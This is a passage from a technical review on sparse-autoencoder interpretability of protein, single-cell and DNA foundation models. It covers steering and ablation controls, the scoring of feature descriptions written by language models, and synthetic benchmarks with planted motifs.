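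### Steering glycine predictions in ESM-2

Simon and Zou tested features by steering, which means setting a feature to a chosen value and letting the model continue. If *c* is the chosen value, the new activation vector is

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (c - f_i(\mathbf{x}))\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Simon and Zou chose three features that are active on the repeating pattern in collagen, where every third residue is glycine. The test sequence had seven residues, with a glycine in second place, a hidden residue three places later and mostly prolines elsewhere. Turning the features up at the visible glycine alone made ESM-2 more likely to predict glycine at the hidden position. In longer sequences, the effect continued over several repeats, getting weaker each time. Three features that detect glycine in general changed the prediction only at the position where they were turned up.

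This comparison is a good control because both groups of features concern glycine, but only one affects a residue three places away. It shows that ESM-2 can use the periodic features to predict other residues, but not exactly what those features represent. "Every third residue is glycine" would explain the result, but so would "this residue recurs three places later". Repeating the test with alanine in place of the visible glycine would help separate the two. ESM-2 should then predict more alanine at the hidden position if the second label is right, but still predict glycine if the first is.

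A feature's label usually describes when it is active, while steering shows how its direction affects the output. In language models, the two can disagree. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared scores used to find features relevant to an answer with the effects of steering those features. The score and the steering effect had opposite signs in 21–50% of cases, depending on the setting.

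An effect can also look specific because of how the researcher chose the label. In the atlas, Kendiukhov switched off 50 annotated Geneformer features and compared the change in predictions for genes covered by each feature's annotation with the change for all other genes. The median ratio was 2.36. But the annotations came from the genes on which each feature was most active, and switching a feature off alters the activations only where it is active. A ratio above 1 is therefore likely even if the label is wrong. For scGPT the ratio was 0.98, which is indistinguishable from general damage by the criterion in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026). However, Kendiukhov had replaced scGPT's real expression values with a constant, so this was a poor test.

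### Matched controls for ablation and steering

| Compare the effect with | To rule out |
|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations without changing any feature | Errors in the autoencoder's reconstruction |
| Random directions and unrelated features, changed by the same amount in the same layer | Effects that any change of that size would have |
| Genes or residues where the feature is equally active but the label doesn't apply | Effects that depend only on where the feature is active |
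| Features for a simpler property, such as glycine in general | A simpler explanation for the effect |
| Inputs for which two possible labels predict different outcomes | A label that is close but wrong |

The second control would have helped with a steering experiment in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping*. Kendiukhov multiplied the activity of 14 features by five in immature immune cells. The three features from the last layer moved the model's output towards that of mature cells every time, but only by about 0.001 to 0.0025 in cosine similarity. Without random features from the same layer for comparison, it isn't clear that these three are related to maturity.

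Steering unrelated features as a control can also help distinguish a specific effect from general damage to the output. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), steering one group of language-model features made the model write placeholder text in about 10% of outputs and damaged 4%. Steering an unrelated group of matched size damaged 54% of outputs but never produced placeholder text.

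"The same amount" can mean an equal change in the activations or in the model's overall output. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) gives an example in which an intervention reversed a language model's preference under the second definition but not the first, so it is safer to report results under both.

Genes need matching too, because highly expressed genes are easier to measure and often dominate a model's predictions. *Towards a knowledge-enhanced single-cell foundation model* (2026) compared each known target of a transcription factor with a non-target that had similar expression and was detected about as often. The same matching would work for ablation and CRISPRi tests.

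If switching off a feature has no effect, the model may still use it, because other features can carry the same information. Kendiukhov found that switching off two related features together had only 74% of the sum of their separate effects, and for three features the figure was 59%. Researchers should also switch off related features as a group before concluding that the model doesn't use any one of them.

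## Labelling features with language models

Swiss-Prot concepts label less than 20% of InterPLM's features. Some of the others may be noise, but some respond to patterns that Swiss-Prot doesn't record. For example, feature f/8386 detects a hexapeptide beta helix, a coil-shaped structure found in proteins with many different functions. To label these features, researchers give a language model examples of proteins that activate a feature and ask it to describe what they have in common. However, a language model can write a plausible description of almost any group of proteins.

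### Making and scoring descriptions in InterPLM

Simon and Zou tried this on 1,200 randomly selected features. For each feature, they followed these steps:

1. They searched 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins and recorded the feature's highest activation in each one, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. They picked about 40 examples: ten proteins from the top tenth of the scale, two from each lower tenth and ten in which the feature was inactive.
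3. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, a table with each protein's Swiss-Prot metadata, its highest activation, and the positions and types of its active residues.
4. Claude wrote a detailed description and a one-sentence summary.
5. They gave Claude a second set of proteins with metadata but no activations, and it used the description to predict each protein's highest activation.

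The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, and its median was 0.72. Simon and Zou left out features if they found fewer than 20 proteins with activations in the top 30% of the scale, so the result doesn't cover features that are rarely strongly active.

The mix of test proteins makes a correlation of 0.72 fairly easy to reach. The table shows what two crude rules would score on a set with the standard mix, assuming every protein lies in the middle of its tenth of the scale.

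| Rule | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Predict 1 if the feature is active at all, otherwise 0 | 0.71 |
| Predict 1 for the ten most strongly active proteins, otherwise 0 | 0.75 |

A description could therefore reach the median just by sorting proteins into two groups, without any information about where in the protein the feature is active. Claude probably sorted some proteins wrongly and made up for it by getting some of the strengths right, but the score doesn't separate the two.

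The test also uses few negatives, and they are easy. For example, a description might fit 90% of the proteins that activate a feature and 5% of all others. If the feature is active in 1% of proteins, only 15% of the proteins that fit the description would activate it. Yet a random set of ten inactive proteins has a 60% chance of containing none that fit, so the test would often fail to show that the description is too broad. Proteins that are related to the active ones but don't activate the feature would make better negatives.

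### What the metadata gives away

Claude had the metadata both when it wrote the description and when it made its predictions. If the metadata lists every protein that strongly activates the feature as a kinase, Claude can write "active on kinases" and then predict high activation for every other protein listed as a kinase. The label will also agree with Swiss-Prot's kinase annotations, but this isn't evidence for the label, because Claude copied it from those annotations.

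This could explain another of Simon and Zou's results. The accuracy of a feature's description correlated at only 0.11 with how well the feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept. They suggest that language models can describe many features that don't fit existing annotations. But the concept score depends on which residues are active, while the description score depends only on which proteins are. A feature that marks an unannotated spot in one enzyme family would have a low concept score, yet Claude could still predict its activity from the family name. The description of f/8386 was less accurate than those of their other two examples, and Simon and Zou suggest that the varied functions of its proteins made prediction harder. Varied functions would be expected to have this effect if Claude relies heavily on the metadata.

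A metadata-only baseline would measure how much. For each test protein, the researcher finds the example protein with the most similar metadata and copies its activation, without using a description. The gain from the description is then

$$\Delta r = r_{\text{description and metadata}} - r_{\text{metadata only}}$$

If the baseline scores 0.65 and the full method scores 0.72, the description adds little. A second baseline replaces the description with one written for another feature active in the same protein family. If the score barely changes, the description isn't specific to its feature.

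Simon and Zou drew the examples and the test proteins from the same 50,000 proteins, so a test protein can be a close relative of an example. Claude could then correctly predict the feature's activation on it even from a description that holds for only one family. Splitting the proteins by homology, so that close relatives stay in the same set, would prevent this.

### Predicting which residues are active

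A protein-level test can't distinguish a label for a family from a label for a site within that family. Suppose a feature is active on only one histidine in every kinase domain, and each domain is 250 residues long. "Kinase domain" and "the histidine in the kinase's catalytic loop" predict activity in the same proteins, so they get the same protein-level score. At the residue level, the histidine label has an F1 of 1, while "kinase domain" has a precision of 1/250 and an F1 of about 0.008.

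One of Simon and Zou's own features, f/9046, has a description of the broader kind. Claude's description emphasised that the feature identifies enzymes that transfer sugars from a carrier molecule called UDP. The feature activates on residues next to where these enzymes bind the UDP sugar. Simon and Zou worked that out from one protein with annotated binding sites, since most of the proteins that activate the feature have no such annotations.

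In a residue-level test, the predictor would get the description and a protein's sequence, without its name or annotations, and mark the residues where it expects activity. The researcher can then compute F1 or PR-AUC as for any other detector. Language models may recognise a famous protein from its sequence, so obscure proteins are better. Silberg and colleagues found 615 features that were active on consistently similar structures in unannotated proteins from environmental samples. These features would be good test cases because the proteins have no curated metadata to copy.

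### Gujral and colleagues' protein-level labels

Gujral, Bafna and colleagues also used Claude to label features, in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations* (2025). According to MIT News' *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, Claude compared the features with what was already known about each protein, such as its family, molecular function and location in the cell. A typical description linked a feature to proteins that carry ions or amino acids across the cell's outer membrane. The features most often corresponded to protein families and certain functions, including several metabolic processes.

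That result depends partly on the information Claude was given. A labeller given protein families, functions and locations will mostly produce labels of those kinds. A feature that responded to an unusual run of amino acids could still be labelled with a family name if most of the proteins containing that run were related.

James Fraser, a biophysicist who did not take part in the study, described the approach as "AI interpreting AI" in an interview with Lius in *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent*, and said it was very hard to work out directly what the features reveal. His concern is reasonable for descriptions that only another language model has checked. It applies less to a description that yields a prediction about particular residues, because a researcher can compare that prediction with the activations.

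### The 16,384 ESMC labels

Biohub has published descriptions of all 16,384 features in one ESMC dictionary. Its release page credits the model and its dictionaries to a 2026 preprint by Candido, Hayes and colleagues, *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*. The page describes the labelling system as an agentic pipeline that maps features to known biology from protein databases, with language models carrying out the steps by themselves. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* identifies the labelling model as OpenAI's GPT-5. The largest groups of labels are structural motifs (3,096 features), ligand-binding sites (2,984) and domains (2,254). Another 1,189 labels describe catalytic functions.

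Giving every ESMC feature a description doesn't mean that they all have clear meanings. Nearly half of the single-cell features that Claye and colleagues studied had no interpretation, so some ESMC features probably have none either.

Neither the release page nor the model card, Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders*, gives an error rate for the descriptions. Anyone who relies on them should check a random sample from each category, since a label like "rich in glycine" is much easier to get right than one describing a catalytic mechanism. The labels apply only to this dictionary, which Biohub trained on layer 60. Biohub offers others with up to 131,072 features. According to the model card, a general feature for metal binding in a small dictionary may split into separate features for zinc fingers and calcium-binding loops in a larger one.

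In the enzyme study, a simple classifier trained on ESMC features sorted 4,868 microbial enzymes into 161 classes. It was right 78.9% of the time when given only which features were most active, and 85.6% when also given their strengths. BLASTp, a standard similarity search, was right 80.5% of the time. These results don't test whether the feature descriptions are correct, because the classifier used only the activations.

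The study then looked up the descriptions of the features most informative about each broad type of enzyme. For hydrolases, which use water to break chemical bonds, the top feature's description mentions the arrangement of catalytic residues in one common hydrolase fold. The study presents such matches as evidence of face validity. However, the enzymes came from Swiss-Prot, and the labelling agents also drew on protein databases, so the description and the enzyme class could both come from the same records.

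The hydrolase feature is also only weakly informative. Its mutual information with enzyme type, a measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, was 0.025. Knowing the feature therefore removes at most about 5% of the uncertainty about whether an enzyme is a hydrolase. The description may still be correct, since many hydrolases have other folds, but the feature can't explain much of the classifier's accuracy.

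One could test the labels directly by giving a person or a language model only the descriptions of a protein's active features and asking for the enzyme type. Repeating this with the descriptions shuffled among features would give the accuracy expected by chance.

### Separating the feature from its description

A feature may get a low description score because it has no clear meaning or because the language model described it badly. Jedryszek and Crook tested these explanations separately on the structure predictor Boltz-1, using a dictionary of 2,048 features from the middle of the network.

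An intruder task tested whether each feature was coherent, without needing a description of it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given five short stretches of protein with some residues highlighted. The feature was active in four, and the model had to find the fifth. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Of 141 features, 17 passed by reaching an accuracy of at least 50%. With 40 trials each, features would almost never pass by guessing.

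But the task mostly measured whether the highlighted residues were the same amino acid. A rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids was right in 36.3% of trials, slightly more than Claude's 34.3%, and 16 of the 17 features also passed with this rule. This may be partly because the prompt told Claude to start from the identity of the residues. Jedryszek and Crook recommend choosing intruders with the same highlighted amino acid, so that they can be identified only from the context.

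In a separate step, Claude wrote a one-sentence description of each feature. Jedryszek and Crook split each description into a claim about the residue, such as "cysteine", and a claim about its context, such as "zinc-binding site". They chose the matching database category by hand before computing any results, then measured how much more common the context was where the feature was active:

$$E = \frac{P(\text{context} \mid \text{active, residue } X)}{P(\text{context} \mid \text{residue } X)}$$

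Both probabilities are calculated only over residues of the amino acid named in the description. If cysteines make up 1.4% of residues, a feature that simply detects cysteines would show about 71-fold enrichment for disulfide bonds when measured against all residues. Among cysteines alone the ratio is 1, so the claim about bonds fails.

The residue claims held up for all 17 features, which is unsurprising because Claude had seen the highlighted residues. The context claims held up in 11 of the 16 cases that Jedryszek and Crook could test. They held up for 9 of the 10 features that were active on a small share of their preferred amino acid, but for only 2 of the 6 that responded to it in many contexts, though often weakly. The sample is small, but the results suggest that Claude tended to add biological context to plain amino acid detectors.

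A description that passes validation can still predict a feature's activity poorly. One feature was active on the histidine of the His-Arg-Asp motif, which is part of the catalytic loop in kinases. The motif was 114 times as common among the histidines that activated the feature as among histidines in general. But the feature was active on only 9 of the 23 copies of the motif in the data, so someone who used the description to predict activity at every copy would be wrong about 14 of them.

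A feature can be meaningful even if it fails the intruder task. Feature 329 narrowly failed with an accuracy of 42%, but its link with zinc binding was consistent with the database.

Jedryszek and Crook also looked for an efficient way to choose which features to send to the language model. Features that reappeared when they retrained the dictionary from other random starts were more likely to pass the intruder task, but filtering this way would have discarded all four zinc-binding features and the catalytic histidine feature. Selecting features that were mostly active on one amino acid needed no retraining and found 14 of the 17 that passed, though the judge also favours such features.

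### How much the scores depend on the pipeline

Small technical choices can change these scores a lot. When Jedryszek and Crook limited Claude's answers to 16 tokens, its accuracy on 20 known amino acid detectors was 17%, slightly worse than guessing. When they raised the limit to 512 tokens, its accuracy was 97%. Without those known detectors as a control, they might have concluded that the features made no sense.

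A wider test comes from text models. In 2026, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, rescored the same features while changing one part of the pipeline at a time: the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the language model that wrote the descriptions, or the wording of the descriptions. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation:

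$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within features}}}$$

This measure is 1 if every feature keeps the same score when the pipeline changes, and close to 0 if the differences between features don't persist. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. The table shows two of the four scores tested. In simulation, a language model predicts a feature's activation on each token, much as Claude predicted activation for each protein in InterPLM. In detection, the model sorts passages into those that activate the feature and those that don't.

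| What changed | Simulation, Pythia-160M | Simulation, Apertus-8B | Detection, Pythia-160M | Detection, Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Model writing the descriptions | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the descriptions | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Rewording a description had little effect, but drawing new examples almost completely changed the ranking of features. For simulation, detection and a third score, the top ten features from two draws overlapped about as much as expected by chance, or less. Average scores were steadier, with the mean detection score on Pythia-160M staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text.

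In all cases, these choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of autoencoder did. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that published differences between autoencoders may be due to differences between pipelines. That is a fair warning, but the type of autoencoder would also account for little variation if the three types they compared were about equally interpretable.

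Protein descriptions depend on similarly small samples. With 38 test proteins, a correlation of 0.72 has a 95% interval of about 0.52 to 0.85, even if nothing else in the pipeline changes. InterPLM's median over 1,200 features is much more certain than any single feature's score. Anyone who wants to pick out the best-described features should therefore average each feature's score over several draws of proteins. A comparison of two dictionaries should use the same language model, prompts and sampling rules for both.

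### Naming sets of genes

For single-cell models, the labeller gets a list of genes instead of a table of proteins. Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues tested five language models on this task in *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function* (*Nature Methods*, 2025). They asked each model for the common function of a gene set, the reasoning behind it and a confidence score. For sets taken from the Gene Ontology, GPT-4 proposed a function similar to the curated name in 73% of cases. This task is easier than labelling a feature, because each set has a known theme and GPT-4's training data probably included descriptions of many of the same genes.

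GPT-4 found a common function for 45% of gene clusters from laboratory data, which resemble a feature's gene list more closely. Standard enrichment tests found a common function for more of the clusters, but GPT-4's names were more specific and covered more of the genes.

Hu and colleagues also included random sets of genes, which should have no common function. GPT-4 gave 87% of them a confidence of zero, while the other four models, which included GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, often confidently named a function. All five models are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones, but random sets are still a useful control. A researcher can mix random gene lists, or random proteins with made-up activations, with the real features and count how many get a confident label. If 13% of the random lists and 60% of the real features get one, then some of the confident labels on real features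 are meaningless too.

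## Testing methods on sequences with planted patterns

Researchers know the right answer in advance when they test a method on random gene lists. Those who study regulatory DNA also write artificial sequences that follow a rule they chose, train a network on them, and check whether an interpretation method recovers the rule. The planted patterns are fully annotated, and shared ancestry can't distort the annotations. Most of these benchmarks test attribution methods, which estimate how much each base contributes to a prediction. Nobody appears to have published a benchmark that trains sparse autoencoders on regulatory DNA with planted patterns, but the same designs would work for them.

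### Building a benchmark

A typical benchmark has six steps:

1. Generate background sequences by drawing bases at random or by shuffling real DNA.
2. Draw copies of each motif from its position weight matrix, a table of the protein's preference for each base at each position. For GATA1, about half of the copies would start with A and half with T.
3. Insert the copies under chosen rules of spacing, order and combination.
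4. Label each sequence according to the rule.
5. Train a network to predict the labels.
6. Compare the interpretation method's output with the inserted motifs and the rule.

*inMOTIFin* (Ferenc, Martini and colleagues, 2026) describes software for the first three steps. Users can set the number, orientation and position of the motifs, fix the distance between them, or group motifs that should tend to occur together. The program saves the position of every insertion in a file, which serves in place of a database's annotations.

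### An example with two motifs

Suppose a sequence is positive only if the TAL1 motif (CAGATG) comes 10 to 20 bases before a GATA1 motif. A benchmark could use 1,000 sequences of each kind below, all 200 bases long.

| Group | TAL1 motif | GATA1 motif | Gap in bases | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid pair | Yes | Yes | 10–20 | Positive |
| Wrong gap | Yes | Yes | 0–9 or 21–40 | Negative |
| TAL1 only | Yes | No | – | Negative |
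| GATA1 only | No | Yes | – | Negative |

Each group of decoys tests whether a network has learned a particular shortcut. A network that detects only TAL1 classifies 50% of the sequences correctly, and one that detects both motifs but ignores the gap classifies 75% correctly. Without the wrong-gap group, the second network would classify every sequence correctly. The wrong gaps need to include some shorter and some longer than the valid range, or the network could learn "closer than 21 bases" instead of the range itself.

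A feature for a motif and a feature for the rule can be active on the same bases. The motif feature is active on every GATA1 site, while the rule feature is active only on GATA1 sites with TAL1 at the right distance before them. The table gives their F1 scores, calculated per site and ignoring chance matches.

| Feature is active on | F1, all planted GATA1 sites | F1, GATA1 sites in valid pairs |
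|---|---|---|
| Every GATA1 site | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| GATA1 sites in valid pairs | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| GATA1 sites exactly 15 bases after TAL1 | 0.06 | 0.17 |

The last row is for a dictionary that splits the rule into eleven features, one for each valid gap. Together they would capture the rule perfectly, but each would score poorly on its own, so it makes sense to score combinations of features too.

A rule feature can exist only in a layer whose receptive field covers both motifs, and a valid pair spans up to 32 bases. The first-layer filters in two common networks cover only 8 and 19 bases, so the absence of a rule feature there is not a failure of the dictionary.

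The dictionary may also learn a combination of motifs instead of the individual motifs. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reports that autoencoders did this regardless of the learning rate or penalty. Showing them only one true feature at a time in 75% of examples mostly didn't help. The toy models had only two hidden dimensions, so larger ones may behave differently, but including decoys with a single motif doesn't guarantee that the dictionary will learn each motif separately.

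### Scoring a dictionary's recovery

*SynthSAEBench (2026)* generates activations directly from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, rather than from sequences, with an average of 34 features active at a time. It matches each learned feature to its closest known feature and computes an F1 score for how well the learned feature's activity predicts the known feature's. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* also uses a second score, the average cosine similarity between paired learned and true directions. When motifs are planted in DNA, researchers know where each motif is but not which direction the network uses for it, so they can use only the first kind of score.

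Averaging F1 over learned features doesn't measure how many of the planted patterns were recovered, so a dictionary containing only perfect GATA1 detectors would score 1. Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee recovery either, since Korznikov and colleagues found that autoencoders could reconstruct synthetic activations well while recovering almost none of the true features.

In *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics*, Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues (2024) used more informative counts: motifs the method missed, motifs it found more than once, and patterns that matched no relevant motif. Their network, ARGMINN, is trained in a way that encourages each first-layer filter to learn one motif, whereas an ordinary network often spreads a motif over several filters. On simulated and real data, ARGMINN generally missed the fewest motifs and found the fewest duplicates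 and unmatched patterns. Clustering attribution scores recovered many of the relevant motifs, but less accurately and with many duplicates.

These counts would suit a dictionary well, although an unmatched pattern is clearly an error only in simulated data.

### Networks that solve the task without the rule

*Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences* used 60,000 random sequences of 200 bases. A third contained the ELF1 motif, a third the SIX5 motif, and a third both. Only sequences with both counted as positive. AP1 and TAL1 motifs appeared at random as distractors. The study's evidence that the network had learned the interaction between ELF1 and SIX5 is that it classified held-out sequences with 100% accuracy.

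But a network can solve this task by addition. Suppose its output starts at log-odds of −6 and rises by 4 for each of the two motifs present, counting each motif once. One motif gives −2, a 12% probability of a positive label, and both give +2, or 88%. Every sequence gets the right label, though no unit inside the network has to represent the pair. A dictionary with only an ELF1 feature and a SIX5 feature would describe this network correctly.

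Adding up motif scores can't solve the TAL1–GATA1 task, because valid pairs and wrong-gap decoys contain the same motifs. *BaGGLS (2025)* uses a rule of this harder kind, in which the two halves of the REST motif must occur in a set order and at a set spacing. Its deliberately simple network, trained on 35,000 generated sequences of 500 bases, reached an average AUC of 0.91. The network therefore hadn't learned the rule perfectly, and an interpretation method shouldn't be penalized for missing any part of the rule that the network didn't learn.

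An attribution map that highlights the right motifs is weak evidence of what a network has learned. *Beyond Motif Localization* tested five attribution methods on synthetic DNA and checked whether the signs of the scores satisfied the logic of the planted rule. The methods located motifs well but often failed this check when a rule required several motifs together or depended on context. The maps also kept their structure as the study progressively randomised the network's parameters.

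### Prakash and colleagues' realistic simulations

Planted motifs stand out more against random backgrounds than real motifs do in a genome. Real motifs also occur in preferred positions and combinations, and many copies lie in DNA that isn't active in the cell type under study. *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models* (Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje, 2022) presents a benchmark that keeps these properties.

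The positive sequences began as 400-base stretches of accessible DNA from five human cell lines. A motif-finding program located enriched motifs in them. Each sequence was then shuffled, preserving how often each pair of neighbouring bases occurred, and the motif copies were put back in their original places. The negatives came from DNA accessible only in other cell types. They kept their own motif copies, but on backgrounds made by shuffling positive sequences, so GC content couldn't distinguish them from the positives.

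The task was much harder than the simpler benchmarks. The networks had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.85 and PR-AUCs of 0.36 to 0.54, compared with chance PR-AUCs of 0.08 to 0.16. Prakash and colleagues tested 19 versions of six kinds of interpretation method. They ranked the bases in each sequence by importance and computed a PR-AUC for the planted motifs.

A version of GradCAM, a method borrowed from image recognition, did poorly here, although it had done well in an earlier benchmark that inserted a TAL1 motif at random into 1,000-base sequences. GradCAM gives each filter a single weight for the whole sequence, so it can't show that a motif matters only near the centre or beside another motif. This hardly mattered in the earlier benchmark, because one filter could detect the six-base TAL1 core and its position was irrelevant. A dictionary that recovers isolated motifs from random DNA could similarly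 fail on realistic sequences.

Prakash and colleagues' answer key is imperfect because it came from a motif-finding program. Changing one base at a time and measuring the effect on the output scored slightly below the best method, DeepLIFT. They suggest that a single change may not be enough to disrupt a motif, or that some planted motifs lack the context they need to matter and the network correctly ignores them. Under the second explanation, changing single bases scores lower even though it describes the network more faithfully.

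*SPARLING (2023)* trains networks with an extremely sparse middle layer and compares the active units with known motifs. It also did worse on real biology, in this case RNA splicing, than in three other domains that fitted its assumptions better. On splicing, it identified motifs better than a matched random baseline but missed more of them.

### Chance copies of planted motifs

A planted motif can also occur by chance in the random sequence around it. *mLS-GKM (2026)* inserted one to three copies of a motif into each of 15,000 random sequences of 500 bases, using a different motif for each of three datasets. From the study's base frequencies, we would expect about 720 chance copies of the FOXK2 motif (GTAAACA) on the strand with the insertions, but only about 6 of the longer SP1 motif (GGGGAGGGG). Neither number matters much compared with the roughly 30,000 planted copies per dataset, and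 the study recovered all three motifs.

The GATA1 motif is a bigger problem because it matches one position in 1,024. In the two-motif example, the 4,000 sequences would contain about 700 accidental copies as well as the 3,000 planted ones. A perfect GATA1 detector would have a precision of about 0.81 if the answer key listed only planted sites. About 11 of the 1,000 TAL1-only decoys would also have an accidental GATA1 site at a valid distance, so their labels would be wrong.

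Prakash and colleagues scanned the finished sequences again and recorded accidental copies of the motifs along with the planted ones. Researchers can then relabel or discard any decoy that satisfies the rule. Using only long, distinctive motifs would avoid most accidental copies but make the benchmark too easy. Ferenc and colleagues found that motif-discovery programs consistently recovered such motifs but often missed shorter or more variable ones. The limit for recovery was about six bases with an average of 1.4 bits each, although the programs' settings determined the minimum length.

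### Schuster's simulated gene expression

Schuster tested sparse autoencoders on simulated expression data, where the planted patterns were regulatory programmes rather than motifs. Each cell has 100 programmes with random strengths **x**, and three steps turn them into the expression of 20,000 genes:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}, \qquad \mathbf{x}'' = \mathbf{x}' \odot \mathbf{a}, \qquad \mathbf{y} = \mathbf{M}\mathbf{x}''$$

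Here **b** is a technical shift that depends on which of three batches the cell is in. The entries of **a** are 1 for the roughly 30% of programmes that the cell type uses and 0 for the rest. The matrix **M** connects each gene to about a tenth of the programmes, and ⊙ denotes entrywise multiplication.

Schuster trained an ordinary autoencoder to compress the genes into 150 numbers, then trained sparse autoencoders on those numbers. The table gives the highest correlations between the planted variables and the features or components of each method. It leaves out **a**, for which several of the reported maximum correlations are negative and hard to interpret.

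| Method | Programmes in use (**x″**) | With batch shift (**x′**) | Original strengths (**x**) | Batch shift (**b**) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| Principal components | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Independent components | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.01 |
| Singular value decomposition | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.62 |

Schuster concludes that sparse autoencoders have no advantage over these simpler methods for recovering known variables, though they may help to find unknown ones.

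The low scores for the original strengths are partly unavoidable. When a cell type doesn't use a programme, the programme's strength doesn't affect the genes. If 30% of cells use a programme, even a perfect reading of the data would have a correlation of only about √0.3 ≈ 0.55 with its original strength. Independent component analysis came close to that limit, while the sparse autoencoder fell well short of it.

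The simulation also favours the simpler methods. The network had 150 dimensions for 100 programmes, enough to give each programme its own direction without superposition, the problem that sparse autoencoders are meant to solve. A simulation with thousands of programmes would be a fairer test.

Schuster also compared each feature's links to genes with **M** and recovered 75% to 95% of the connections, depending on the threshold for a link. These percentages are hard to interpret without a chance level. At the loosest threshold, the 20th percentile of similarity, 80% of all gene–feature pairs would count as links, so a feature with random links would cover about 80% of any programme's genes.

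### Checking which rule the model uses

The network may have learned a different rule from the one that generated the labels, so before judging an interpretation method, researchers should test the network on counterfactual sequences, which differ only in the part of the rule under test. Nagai and colleagues describe three tests. Removing a motif shows whether the prediction depends on it, inserting it into randomised sequences shows whether it is enough to produce the prediction, and moving it shows whether position matters. Averaging over many background sequences reduces the influence of chance patterns.

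For the two-motif example, the researcher can measure the interaction at each gap *g*:

$$I(g) = \overline{f(\text{TAL1},\, \text{GATA1 at gap } g) - f(\text{TAL1}) - f(\text{GATA1}) + f(\text{neither})}$$

Here *f* is the network's output in log-odds, and the bar denotes an average over backgrounds. If the network learned the spacing rule, *I*(*g*) should be high for *g* from 10 to 20 and lower elsewhere. If it only learned that both motifs must be present, the curve should be flat. The scale matters because the network that solved the ELF1–SIX5 task by addition has an interaction of zero in log-odds but 0.64 in probabilities.

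The same formula works for a feature if its activation replaces *f*. Nagai and colleagues consider such a test more direct than motif enrichment or overlap with annotations, the usual evidence for features of DNA models. One could apply the test to existing dictionaries, such as the one for Borzoi in *Learning monosemantic features in multitask DNA regulatory sequence models*, without training anything new. However, a model trained on genomes may behave unpredictably on random backgrounds, so repeating the test in real sequences is worthwhile.

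*The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) shows why such tests are needed. It uses the promoters of *E. coli*, where the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA recognises two short boxes about 17 bases apart. A weak second box can still work if the promoter has certain helper elements, including a stretch rich in A and T before the first box. This stretch doesn't help if it is in the wrong place.

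One study compared the likelihoods that five genomic language models gave to three kinds of sequence: weak promoters, weak promoters with helpers in the right place, and the same promoters with the AT-rich stretch moved. The table shows how often each model gave the higher likelihood to the version with correctly placed helpers. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Model | Preferred to no helpers | Preferred to misplaced helpers |
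|---|---|---|
| HyenaDNA | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Evo 2 (1 billion parameters) | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Nucleotide Transformer | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| GROVER | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Caduceus | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Simple motif model with positions | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Only HyenaDNA's result of 0.63 was significantly above chance after correction for multiple testing. Cheng and Zhang attribute this result to AT content, because adding A and T to the background raised the likelihood in all three models they tested this way. The first comparison alone could have been mistaken for evidence that HyenaDNA had learned to recognize promoters.

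The simple motif model shows that the task is solvable, but Cheng and Zhang built it from the rules being tested. HyenaDNA was trained on human DNA, so there was little reason to expect it to recognize bacterial promoters. The likelihood also adds up predictions for all 100 bases, so composition could mask a small effect of position. A model might still have a feature for correctly spaced promoter boxes, and measuring that feature's activation on the same sequences would test it better than the likelihood does.

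Jiang, Liu and Wang (2025) present a related benchmark, Nullsettes, in *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences*. It rearranges the parts of working DNA into orders that don't work.

### Planting patterns in real cells

Counterfactual sequences reveal a model's rule but don't show whether cells follow it, which a massively parallel reporter assay can test. Researchers synthesise thousands of DNA sequences, place each one beside a reporter gene and measure how much RNA the gene produces. They still choose the pattern, but they measure the outcome in cells instead of assigning it with a labelling rule.

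A researcher could synthesise the TAL1–GATA1 pair at gaps from 0 to 40 bases, along with versions with only one motif or neither. If a feature's activation and the reporter's activity peak at the same gaps, this is good evidence that the feature represents a real regulatory rule. If only the feature peaks, the model may have learned a spacing that is common in genomes but makes no difference in the assay.

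A negative result is harder to interpret, because a genuine motif pair might do nothing on a random background. According to Nagai and colleagues, random sequences can drive gene expression in yeast but are mostly inactive in mammalian cells. Testing the pair in several natural sequences with moderate activity would help. Reporter assays also differ from the genome-wide experiments that supply most training data in their noise and the range of activity they can measure. Some assays keep the DNA outside the chromosomes, where its surroundings are different.

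Libraries built from known motifs are biased because they can only test known mechanisms. To test a feature that matches no database motif, researchers can plant the sequences that activate it most strongly, along with versions changed just enough to no longer activate it.

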